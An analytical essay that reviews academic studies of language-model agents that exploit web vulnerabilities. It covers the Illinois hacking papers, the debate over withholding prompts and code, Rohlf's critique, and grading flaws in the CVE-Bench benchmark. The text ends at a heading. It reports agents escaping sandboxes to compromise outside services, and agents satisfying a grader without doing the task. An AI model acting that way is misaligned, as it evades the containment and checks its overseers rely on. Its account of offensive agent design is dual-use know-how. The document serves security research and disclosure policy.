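# Academic Demonstrations of Language-Model Agents Performing Hazardous Tasks

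## Background: agents, vulnerabilities and what a paper can hold back

Since 2023, university researchers have published studies in which language models carry out dangerous tasks or help people plan them. A group at the University of Illinois used models to break into copies of vulnerable websites. Coscientist, a chemistry system, connected a model to laboratory equipment. In an exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to find out how far non-experts could get in planning to obtain dangerous pathogens. Researchers who do this work have to decide what to publish, because scientists expect a paper to contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, and that detail could also help a criminal.

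Research like this is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. An account of how a model broke into a website helps both an owner who wants to fix the flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it, so authors often withhold some details. Judging whether they withheld the right ones requires some vocabulary, mostly from computer security.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a laboratory instrument, and lets it act in repeated steps towards a goal. If a user asks for the cheapest train from Leeds to York, a chatbot without tools answers from its training data, while an agent opens the timetable, reads the fares, finds that the cheapest one needs a railcard, and looks for another. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the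 autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them harder to evaluate.

The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. In the train example, the scaffold loads the timetable page when the model requests it and feeds the text back to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, a calculator that a model can call on when it has to do arithmetic.

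An agent's model and scaffold are separate parts, which matters a good deal for what is safe to publish. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that anyone can put a newer model into an old scaffold, and the person who wrote the scaffold cannot prevent it. A scaffold that was weak when published can therefore become dangerous later, even if its code stays the same. Their example is an agent for penetration testing, the authorised practice of breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. Its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025.

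### Vulnerabilities, exploits and sandboxes

If a page in a town library's online catalogue shows a reader's loan history without requiring a password, that flaw is a vulnerability. An exploit is the working code or series of actions that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access, in this case to a stranger's loan history. Some of the studies measure whether an agent can identify a vulnerability, and others measure whether it can exploit one.

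When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which dates from 1999. The entry for the library's flaw would have a number, the name of the catalogue software and a sentence or two about the missing password check, and might well contain nothing else. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, one of the Illinois papers, that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker still has to work out the exploit. The list is growing fast. Happe and colleagues report that March and April 2026 had more new CVE numbers than any earlier months, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel attribute the rise in their own numbers to better bug reports, with language models playing a part.

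Suppose the maker of the library software announces the flaw and releases a fix on Monday, and the library installs it on Friday. From Monday to Friday the library has a one-day vulnerability, a flaw that is public but not yet patched on the target system. Despite the name, this gap can last for months. Before Monday, when neither the maker nor the library knew about the flaw, it was a zero-day vulnerability, so called because the people responsible have had zero days to fix it. Researchers also use "zero-day" more loosely. In some studies the flaw is already in the CVE list, but the experimenters hide its description from the agent. This tests whether the agent can find a flaw for itself, but it is a weaker result than finding one that nobody knew about, because the model's training data may have included text about the listed flaw.

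Nearly all of this work takes place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where researchers can try an attack without harming anyone. The library's sandbox would be a copy of its catalogue on a spare laptop, with invented readers and no internet connection. The isolation has to hold, but Happe and colleagues describe tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the sandbox and compromised outside services.

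Many papers report "pass at 5", the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts, which can be much higher than its success rate per attempt. If an agent gets five tries at each of ten sudoku puzzles and solves eight of the puzzles at least once, its pass at 5 is 80%, even if only 20 of its 50 attempts (40%) succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, pass at 5 would equal 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, so a 40% chance per attempt would give about 92%. Real figures tend to be lower because agents repeatedly fail the same hard tasks. Fang and colleagues, for example, reported a pass at 5 of 86.7% and a single-attempt success rate of 40.0%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker's first failure would set off an alarm, and pass at 5 when the attacker can retry unnoticed.

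### Three claims that headlines merge

The claim that "AI can hack websites" might mean that a model did so in a test or that a model helps a person do so. Readers may also take it to mean that publishing the study has made the world more dangerous. Each of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

A model may write a faultless plan for a three-tier wedding cake, and a panel of bakers can confirm that by reading it. Their review doesn't show whether a beginner would bake a better cake with the model than with a cookbook, since the beginner still has to manage the oven. Finding out requires comparing two groups of beginners, one with the model and one without. The difference between their results is the uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an uplift study in these terms, with internet access but no AI as a typical baseline. Neither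 the bakers' review nor the comparison can show whether printing the model's plan in a journal leads to more wedding cakes than there would have been anyway.

Fang and colleagues explicitly separated the first two claims, distinguishing earlier work on "human uplift", where a chatbot assists a human hacker, from their own work on agents that act alone. For software, the first claim can establish much of the danger, because an agent that does the whole job doesn't need a skilled human. It establishes much less for biology and chemistry, where someone still has to carry out the plan in a laboratory.

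The third claim is the hardest to establish because it depends on what attackers would have done if the paper had never come out, which nobody can test. Two concepts can help in thinking about it, one from philosophy and one from the debate over open AI models.

### Information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He set aside false information, though it can also be harmful.

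Bostrom's paper is mostly a list of types of hazard, and three of them bear directly on hazardous demonstrations. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to copy it, and he gave the nuclear bomb as his example. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. An adversary has many ways of doing harm, and a paper that singles out the promising ones means he doesn't have to search for them.

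Withholding has a limit that authors seldom discuss. Cutting a prompt or a block of code from a paper reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because readers can still learn from the abstract that a particular kind of model, given particular tools, can do the task. Authors can hold back the idea only by not publishing, which also keeps it from defenders.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he described as rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

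### Marginal risk

Knowing that some information is hazardous isn't enough to tell how much risk a particular release adds. The usual term for this added risk is marginal risk, which is measured against what people could already do using closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the concept in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

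Kapoor and colleagues broke the assessment into six steps. The first is to specify the threat and who would carry it out, because a lone hacker and a government have different resources. The second and third are to establish how much risk existed without the open model and what defences were already in place. The fourth is to give evidence that the model adds to that risk. The last two are to ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk and to state the assumptions behind the whole analysis. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk.

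One of their worked examples was software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models here to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They said they were assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. That assumption looks much weaker in 2026. Happe and colleagues expect offensive agents to favour attackers in the short term, and they cite a July 2026 ransomware operation as the first on record that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

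The same reasoning applies to papers with little change. The marginal risk of publishing a prompt in an appendix depends on how quickly a competent attacker could write an equally good one. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A paper with its code attached may add a lot of risk compared with no paper, but hardly any compared with the same paper without the code. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

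### What authors can withhold, and how

A study of an agent produces several kinds of material, which differ in how useful they are to an attacker and to a scientist who wants to check the result.

| Material | Use to an attacker | Use to someone checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the written instructions to the model | Saves the work of finding wording that succeeds | Needed for an exact rerun, since wording can change the score |
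| Scaffold code | A working tool, ready for new targets | Shows which tools the agent had and how it used them |
| Target details: which software, which version | A list of places to try | Shows how hard or realistic the tasks were |
| Transcripts: the full log of a run | May contain a working exploit | Direct evidence that a success was real |
| Reference solutions: a worked answer to each task | Often the exploit itself | Proof that each task is solvable, and a standard for grading |
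| Datasets: the collected tasks or questions | Depends heavily on the contents | Lets other teams test newer models on the same tasks |

Under full release, the most open option, authors put everything online. With redaction, they publish the material but remove particular details, such as the name of a target. With on-request access, they keep the material and promise to send it to applicants they approve. Fang and colleagues did this with their prompt after OpenAI asked them not to release it to the public. Under managed access, a third party or a formal programme checks the applicants, so access no longer depends on the authors replying to requests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges much the same options in four levels, from public release through redaction and controlled access to delayed release.

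Delay has the longest history of these. Since the 1990s, security researchers have argued over whether to publish a flaw at once, which forces the owner to act, or to tell the owner privately and publish after a repair. The second practice, called responsible or coordinated disclosure, largely won. It works because a flaw has an owner. The library's software company can fix the catalogue page, and once every library has installed the repair, the exploit is close to useless. Happe and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't fit this scheme because it has no particular target. There is no company to notify and no repair to wait for. They compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing.

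Most authors have not explained their decisions about release. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an offensive agent. The authors had released their code in 21 of them. Another six papers contained offensive prompts but no code. In only four had the authors withheld material or restricted access to it and given security as the reason. The remaining 23 contained no information on whether the agent was available, so a reader can't tell whether the silence reflects caution, commercial interest or lack of time.

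### Two tests for a decision to withhold

The first test, which applies the idea of marginal risk, is whether withholding something denied attackers what they lacked. Withholding a working exploit for a flaw that thousands of organisations have yet to patch probably passes, but withholding a page of instructions probably fails if a competent person could rewrite it in an afternoon, even if doing so looks responsible. The answer can change over time, because a newer model may need far less help from its prompt or scaffold than the one in the study did.

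The second test is whether other scientists could still check the result. Exact repetition is the most demanding check, but they could also read the transcripts, rebuild the agent from a description, or have an outsider inspect the material in confidence. Navaie's proposal helps here because it separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. He compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. He also asks authors who withhold something to list what they withheld, justify the decision, provide a route to access, and name a condition for reviewing the decision.

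*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports circuits that could help a future quantum computer break the cryptography of some digital currencies, but it keeps the circuits secret. It instead includes a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for convincing others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone can use the proof to check that the researchers have a circuit of a stated size that does the key calculation correctly on most inputs. It is hard to see how most agent studies could do the same, because a typical result is that a model got into a website on two tries out of five and a person decided what counted as getting in.

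Without such a device, withholding details can considerably hinder science. Fang and colleagues could not establish why another team's agent had done much worse than theirs, because that team had not released its details. Their best guess was the prompt, and they were withholding their own prompt from readers.

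## Sandboxed hacking experiments with withheld prompts

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released three papers on hacking agents in 2024. In February, the group tested agents on practice websites. In April, Fang and colleagues tested them on one-day vulnerabilities in real software, giving them a public description of each flaw, and kept the prompt private. In June, the group tested agents without the descriptions. All three papers outline how the agents worked, but none includes the full prompts.

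### Practice websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built 15 sandboxed websites with working databases and known flaws. They rated four flaws easy, six medium and five hard. One of the easy flaws let a visitor send commands to the database through a form, an attack so common that it probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. Exploiting one of the hard flaws required combining two techniques.

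The main agent was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a browser, a terminal, a tool for running code, and six documents about web hacking that the researchers had found on the public web. The researchers asked it to hack each site without saying which flaw to look for. A run succeeded if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing a user's private data, within ten minutes. They ran the agent five times on each site.

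GPT-4 succeeded at least once in five runs on 11 of the 15 sites (a pass at 5 of 73.3%) and in 32 of 75 runs overall (42.7%). It exploited all the easy flaws, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, exploited one flaw, and eight open models exploited none. Lack of knowledge only partly explains these failures. OpenChat 3.5, an open model, tried the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its runs but could not use the site's replies to adjust it.

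The researchers then tested the agent with parts removed. When they removed either the documents or the detailed prompt, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. When they removed both, its success rate fell to 13%. They withheld the prompt and the documents' titles from publication, so the missing material made a large difference to what the agent could do in early 2024. But an attacker may not have struggled to replace it, because the documents were already public and the researchers summarised the prompt, which mostly encouraged the model to be persistent and to vary its approach.

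They estimated that an average run cost $4.19, or $9.81 per hacked site at a 42.7% success rate. For a human expert, they assumed five attempts of 20 minutes each at $50 an hour, or about $80. They called these figures rough, and the 20 minutes was a guess they made after doing several of the hacks by hand.

The researchers also tested their best agent outside the sandbox, on about 50 live websites they had picked because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. They tried to contact the site's creator, failed, and kept the site's name out of the paper. They don't report asking any of the owners for permission beforehand. In their impact statement, they cite the sandbox as the precaution that kept the work legal and away from real systems, and don't mention the live test.

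The 73.3% success rate on the practice sites isn't comparable to the one find in 50 live sites, because every practice site had a flaw and nobody knows how many of the live ones did.

### One-day vulnerabilities

Tests on practice sites had not shown whether an agent could hack software that people actually use. For the April paper, Fang and colleagues collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 from the CVE list and one from an academic study. Most affected websites, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and in a program for managing containers, which are isolated environments for running software. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers included only flaws they could reproduce in a sandbox, which ruled out closed-source products and many open-source cases with missing components or vague descriptions.

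The agent had only 91 lines of code, including debugging statements, and a prompt of 1,056 tokens, or perhaps 800 English words. It could use a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, file editing and web search, and it could read the CVE description of the flaw. The researchers ran the same ten models as in February in this scaffold and judged by hand whether each exploit had worked. For comparison, they tried ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source security tools widely used by professional testers.

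GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in 40% of single runs. The other nine models and the two security tools exploited none, although the authors could not run the tools on several of the flaws. One of GPT-4's two failures was on a site it couldn't navigate. The other was on a flaw with a detailed description in Chinese, which the authors thought might have confused an agent prompted in English.

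GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. The model exploited nine of those 11 (82%), so memorised exploits can't account for most of its success.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%), though it identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases. The paper concludes that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

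### How much the April figures can bear

A run with GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average. Almost all of this paid for text that the model read, about 347,000 tokens a run, as against 1,700 that it wrote. Dividing by the success rate of single runs gives the cost per successful exploit:

$3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80

The paper compares this $8.80 per success with $25 for a human expert, based on half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and calls the agent 2.8 times cheaper. But the $8.80 counts repeated successes against the same flaw. All 75 runs would have cost about $264 and produced 30 successes against only 13 different flaws, or about $20 per flaw. Someone who stopped after the first success would pay less than $20, while the $25 assumes that the expert never fails. Neither figure includes the researchers' time setting up the software and checking the results. The agent was probably cheaper than an expert,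 but the 2.8 estimate is not very reliable.

The 86.7% also sounds more exact than it is. Fifteen is a small number of cases, and if GPT-4 had failed on two more the figure would have been 73%. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate *p* among *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

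For 13 successes out of 15 with the descriptions, this formula gives 0.79 ± 0.17, or roughly 62% to 96%. For the single success without them, it gives about 1% to 30%. These ranges are far enough apart to support the finding that the descriptions helped greatly, even with such a small sample. The 0% scores are less informative than they look, because a model that could exploit one such flaw in ten would still have about a one in five chance of scoring zero on 15.

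These calculations treat the 15 flaws as a random sample from a larger pool, but the researchers used the ones they could reproduce. Flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit, and no formula corrects for that possible bias.

One figure in the April paper can't be right as described. The paper reports that without the description, GPT-4 found 55.6% of the vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. There were 11 of those, and five of 11 is 45.5% while six of 11 is 54.5%. Six would be impossible anyway, because GPT-4 identified only five of the full set of 15. Five of nine does give 55.6%, and GPT-4 exploited nine of the newer vulnerabilities when it had the description, so the researchers may have divided by that number. The figure could also be a slip or reflect an exclusion that the paper doesn't mention. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.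 A table of results for each vulnerability would resolve it, but the paper doesn't include one for the runs without descriptions.

### Teams of agents without the descriptions

When the April agent had no description to work from, it tended to choose one kind of attack and keep trying variations of it instead of going back to try another, which hurt its performance. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* by dividing the work. A planning agent explored the website, a manager assigned jobs, and six other agents carried them out, most of them specialists in one kind of attack. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper, which was first posted in June 2024.

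The test set contained 14 flaws in open-source web software, four of them carried over from April. All were rated medium severity or higher and had become public after GPT-4's training cutoff. They were zero-days only in a loose sense, since each had a CVE entry that the researchers hid from the agents. The researchers reported manually ensuring that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities online.

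With GPT-4 as its model, the team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single runs. These figures are consistent with six of 14 flaws and 13 of 70 runs, rounded down. Each run cost $4.39, so at an 18% success rate, each success cost about $24.40. The estimate for a human expert was $75, assuming an hour and a half of work. Two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, exploited none of the flaws in the same scaffold. They often repeated the same wrong approach, and Llama refused in 31% of cases.

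The lone agent's 7% success rate and the team's 42% come from different sets of flaws, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of teamwork. Zhu and colleagues also ran the April agent, without descriptions, on their own 14 flaws. The team did 2.0 times as well at pass at 5 and 4.3 times as well on single runs. These ratios are consistent with the lone agent having exploited three flaws, once each. If so, the team exploited six flaws to the lone agent's three at pass at 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On single runs the team had 13 successes to three, which is better evidence, though five runs at the same flaw aren't independent. When given the descriptions, the lone agent still did 1.8 times as well as the team, which is consistent with exploiting 11 of the 14 flaws.

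| Experiment with GPT-4 | Flaws exploited at least once in five runs | 95% interval | Single runs that succeeded | Cost per success | Authors' estimate for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice websites | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% | 42.7% | $9.81 | $80 |
| Real flaws, description given | 13 of 15 | 62% to 96% | 40.0% | $8.80 | $25 |
| Real flaws, no description | 1 of 15 | 1% to 30% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
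| Team of agents, no description | 6 of 14 | 21% to 67% | 18% | $24.40 | $75 |

The authors helped the agents in the team by adapting the prompts to each vulnerability and supplying whatever the attack required, such as a user account. Supplying an account may be reasonable, because many real attackers have an ordinary account on the site they attack. But a prompt adapted to a particular flaw could hint at where the flaw is, and readers can't judge how much these prompts revealed without seeing them.

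### What the authors withheld and why

In February, Fang and colleagues appear to have decided on their own to withhold details of their method. They told OpenAI about their findings before publication but mention no request from the company. They argued that security researchers commonly describe a method in general terms, without releasing code or detailed instructions, so that defenders have time to act. They judged that "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits" and offered the details to other researchers on request.

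By April, according to the ethics statement by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI had "explicitly requested that we do not release our prompts to the broader public". They again offered the prompt on request. Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024) reported that OpenAI made the request to keep bad actors from repeating the experiment. Fang and colleagues added that withholding details was normal in machine learning, and cited the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI went on to sell GPT-3, and a company can have reasons besides ethics for keeping a product's details to itself.

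The June paper is the most closed of the three. Zhu and colleagues released neither code nor prompts, because "OpenAI has requested that we keep our agents confidential", and their ethics statement doesn't offer to share them on request. For the April paper, OpenAI's request covered only the prompts, and the text gave other scientists a way to ask for them.

The group had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Kang told Axios that the work technically broke GPT-4's terms of service and could have got his team banned, although OpenAI had been responsive to the team's reports. These three papers are not enough to establish how far companies shape what academics publish.

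*How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024) reports that Kang also suggested OpenAI offer the public a limited model that couldn't do the dangerous tasks and give approved developers a less restricted one. This managed access would restrict the capability, which is a better target than the prompt because it matters much less who has the prompt if the public model can't carry out the attack.

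### Rohlf's objections

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, criticized the first two papers soon after they came out. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the experiments on practice websites didn't compare the agent with existing tools. Testers had for years used ordinary software to find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. Without that comparison, nobody could say whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new, which is the question of marginal risk. He also emphasized that the agent found only one flaw among 50 live sites, and he called that flaw unexploitable. That last claim goes further than the paper, which says only that the site held no personal information and that the authors found no concrete harm.

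In April the group partly addressed the missing comparison by including the two security tools. The comparison was still uneven because, by the group's own account, the tools could not carry out an exploit autonomously. In June the group gave one of its specialist agents ZAP and another a tool that Rohlf had named in his review. That fits Rohlf's view that language models are good for joining existing tools together and running them at scale.

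His objection to the April paper was more serious. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws (not the same 11 that became public after GPT-4's training). The official US vulnerability database linked to all of these exploits, and most were only a few lines long. Because the agent could search the web, it might have found and run someone else's exploit, in which case GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and had not worked out any attack itself. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one of the flaws, without web access, it failed. The description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

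Other evidence also supports Rohlf's account. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, whose headline wrongly calls the vulnerabilities zero-day, reported that GPT-4 needed the complete CVE description and further information from the links in it. Those links could well have led to the exploits that Rohlf found. In the April paper, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws with descriptions. Without them, it identified five flaws but exploited only one. If its main problem had been finding the flaw, it should have exploited most of the five. The descriptions seem to have helped it exploit flaws as well as find them, though five cases are very few, and GPT-4 may have reached its context limit before it could finish.

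But copying can't easily explain all of GPT-4's successes. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so he found none for at least two of the flaws it exploited. The agent also had to get a borrowed exploit working on a live copy of the software, which took it 24 steps on average. The other nine models had the same web search but never succeeded.

The team study gives a better answer, because Zhu and colleagues excluded searches for the flaws. Its agents carried out six exploits without being given the description or looking up the flaw, which is hard to attribute to copying. In one run, an agent exploited a different flaw on the site from the one in the CVE entry. These results show that GPT-4 could do some of what Rohlf doubted when other agents planned and divided the work. They do not show how the April agent achieved its 13 exploits, so his objection to that paper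 stands. Zhu and colleagues also do not explain how they ensured that no agent searched for the flaws, so readers have to take this on trust as well.

Kang and Rohlf disagreed less about the capability itself than their titles suggest. Kang told Dark Reading (*GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, 2024) that GPT-4 could do nothing here that an expert human couldn't, and he told Axios that his group was mainly trying to show a trend. Rohlf accepted that a model finding and running existing exploits was a legitimate demonstration of automation, but he thought it did not change the balance between attackers and defenders.

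That last step doesn't follow. According to Axios, some organisations take up to a month to patch a critical flaw, so an attacker who can run public exploits against many targets within hours of an announcement gains something even if other people wrote every exploit. Koshy (2024), in a reply to Rohlf's piece on the Dailydave security mailing list, wrote that what matters is the speed of the exploit and the speed of patching, and he expected those patching to lose.

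### Did withholding protect anyone?

Rohlf accepted that the researchers were entitled to withhold their material, but he didn't believe that releasing any of it would put systems or people at risk. He argued that bad actors probably had similar tools already and that secrecy mostly deprives defenders.

The April paper gives him considerable support. It names all 15 flaws and describes the scaffold's general design, the list of tools and the gist of the prompt. It leaves out a couple of pages of instructions and 91 lines of code, and cites the shortness of the code as a sign of how simple such agents are to build. A competent programmer could probably have written a workable substitute in a few days. The substitute might have been worse than the original, given how much worse the February agent performed without its detailed prompt, so the withholding may have delayed some less skilled attackers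 for a while. There is no evidence either way. Later work examined whether outsiders could rebuild the agents.

The most useful part of the team study for an attacker may have been the idea of coordinating specialist agents through a planner and manager. When the authors removed both and let the specialists work in random order, the success rate on single runs fell by a factor of 13, so much of the system's success depended on how the agents were arranged. The authors could hardly avoid describing this arrangement in the abstract and drawing a diagram of it, because it was their contribution. In Bostrom's terms, they reduced the data hazard but published the idea hazard. By November 2026, Google had seen criminals and other organised hacking groups adopt multi-agent frameworks, as Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Nothing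 connects those frameworks to the Illinois paper, and dividing work among agents was a common idea in 2024, so the paper's marginal contribution may well be zero.

TechSpot reported that Kang had raised the possibility of security organisations publishing less detail about vulnerabilities, to keep that information from agents like his, but doubted this would work.

The harm to science is easier to establish. Rohlf complained that nobody could verify the April results because the authors had released no data, code or detailed steps. They had offered the prompt on request, and he doesn't mention asking for it. But the prompt would not have answered his main question, whether GPT-4 copied its exploits. He needed logs of the runs, which the authors neither published nor offered. In their ethics statement, they gave a reason for withholding the prompt but not for withholding anything else. A list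 of the web pages the agent opened before each success would have been enough, and it would have given attackers almost no new information because the exploits on those pages were already public.

The other gaps could also be filled without releasing a working agent to everyone. The team could explain the 55.6% by reporting results for each flaw, and an independent reader with confidential access to the prompts could check whether they gave hints. The team was later more open with CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities that it published with code.

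Unverified results are a particular problem when governments use them. Kang told Adams he had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff and hoped his work would inform their decisions. Rohlf worried that research published without its data would strengthen what he called a false narrative that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and need to be controlled.

Later events have gone against his view of the danger. In April 2024 he saw little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. Two years later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Kang's group was right about the trend, but that doesn't repair the evidence in its paper. It is still unknown how many of the 13 exploits in April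 2024 GPT-4 worked out for itself.

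## Exploitation benchmarks published with their code

Outsiders could not check how GPT-4 had produced its exploits in April 2024 because they had neither the agent nor its logs. A benchmark partly avoids this problem because any team with the code can run its own agent on the same fixed set of tasks and score it the same way. Kang's group published one in 2025, and a team from Berkeley and several partners published one more than twenty times as large in May 2026.

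A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores them the same way, so researchers can compare agents from different developers and years, which they can't do from a demonstration of one agent succeeding. In a hacking benchmark, the tasks are usually to exploit known flaws in real software or solve puzzles from hacking competitions. Each target runs in its own sandbox, which the tester can reset after an attack. A program called a grader then checks whether the attack worked, a job that Fang and colleagues did by hand in April 2024. Automatic grading makes it easy to repeat the test on every new model, but an agent can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task.

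### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web applications, each with a known flaw rated critical. All the flaws entered the public record during six weeks in May and June 2024. The researchers left out closed-source products and any flaw they couldn't reproduce. Each task typically took 5 to 24 hours to prepare, including developing an exploit to prove it was solvable.

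An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as making the site unresponsive or logging in as the administrator. Each task comes in two versions, one with the public description of the flaw and one without. The researchers tested three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o: their own team of agents from June 2024, a general-purpose agent called AutoGPT, and an agent from an earlier Stanford benchmark.

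The best result in five attempts was 13% without the descriptions and 25% with them, or about five and ten of the 40 flaws. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the result with descriptions, but its results and conclusion match the figures here.) AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them. Without them, it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same software, and the grader counted that as a success. A CVE-Bench score therefore measures how often an agent can break in, whether through the listed flaw or another one.

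The 13% was much lower than the 42% the team of agents had reached without descriptions in June 2024. The gap is probably too large to be chance, even with so few flaws. In a 2025 talk, also called *CVE-Bench*, Kang said that earlier tests had suggested AI could handle about 60% of real vulnerabilities, and he attributed that estimate to unrepresentative test sets. The prompts may have mattered too, since the June 2024 study adapted them to each flaw, while CVE-Bench builds them from a common template.

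### What the Illinois group released

The group that had kept its prompts private in 2024 now published the vulnerable applications, the graders and the task prompts. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the prompts of all three agents. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, contributed to the benchmark. The impact statement briefly justifies the release on the grounds that the vulnerabilities, exploits and software were already public.

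The researchers did not publish most of the reference exploits. According to the project's code page, uiuc-kang-lab's *CVE-Bench*, they released one as an example in July 2025 and make the others available on request. They don't plan to release them all, "to prevent data contamination", which happens when a test's answers end up in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memorization. This reason is scientific, but withholding the exploits may also have a security benefit.

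Withholding the reference exploits probably does little to hinder attackers on many of the tasks, because the researchers used an already published exploit where one existed, and attackers can find it too. For the other tasks, the researchers worked from the vulnerability's description and any available patch, so their exploit may have been the first complete one. Withholding those exploits does deny attackers something they might lack. It does little harm to research, because other teams can score an agent with the public graders without seeing the answers.

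### Errors in the grading

People who had built CVE-Bench's grader found many of its mistakes, though publishing a grader also lets others find them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks. Three of them, including Kang, also co-wrote CVE-Bench. The checklist's two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill being tested, and that the grader should report success only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular open-source benchmarks they assessed, seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

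They found both kinds of fault in CVE-Bench. For one type of attack, the grader accepted evidence of an attempt as proof of success. For another, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a particular server, but it could pass by contacting the server directly. The researchers noticed something was wrong when agents passed this attack every time. They estimated that the faults inflated agents' success rates by 32.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

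Those figures can't apply to the whole benchmark. Announcing the corrected version in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang wrote that the fixes changed nine tasks and three tasks respectively. Nine tasks are 22.5% of 40, so regrading them can't lower a total score by 32.5 points, and regrading three can't lower it by more than 7.5. The researchers may have measured the drops on the affected tasks alone. If so, the effect on a total score would be at most

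(9 × 32.5 + 3 × 10) ÷ 40 ≈ 8 percentage points

That is much less than 32.5, but still a lot next to a top score of 13%, which came from the uncorrected grader.

The new version also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that had left the administrator's page open to anyone. It generates new secrets for agents to steal instead of storing them in the code, where a future model could learn them.

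Penetrify, an outside company, has since reported errors in the opposite direction. It argued that a successful attack can disrupt the grader, which then fails to record the attack, so the benchmark gives the strongest agents too little credit. This is plausible because the grader runs in the same container as the website under attack. Penetrify could find the problem because it had the code, but it did not calculate a corrected score.

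### From 13% to 90%

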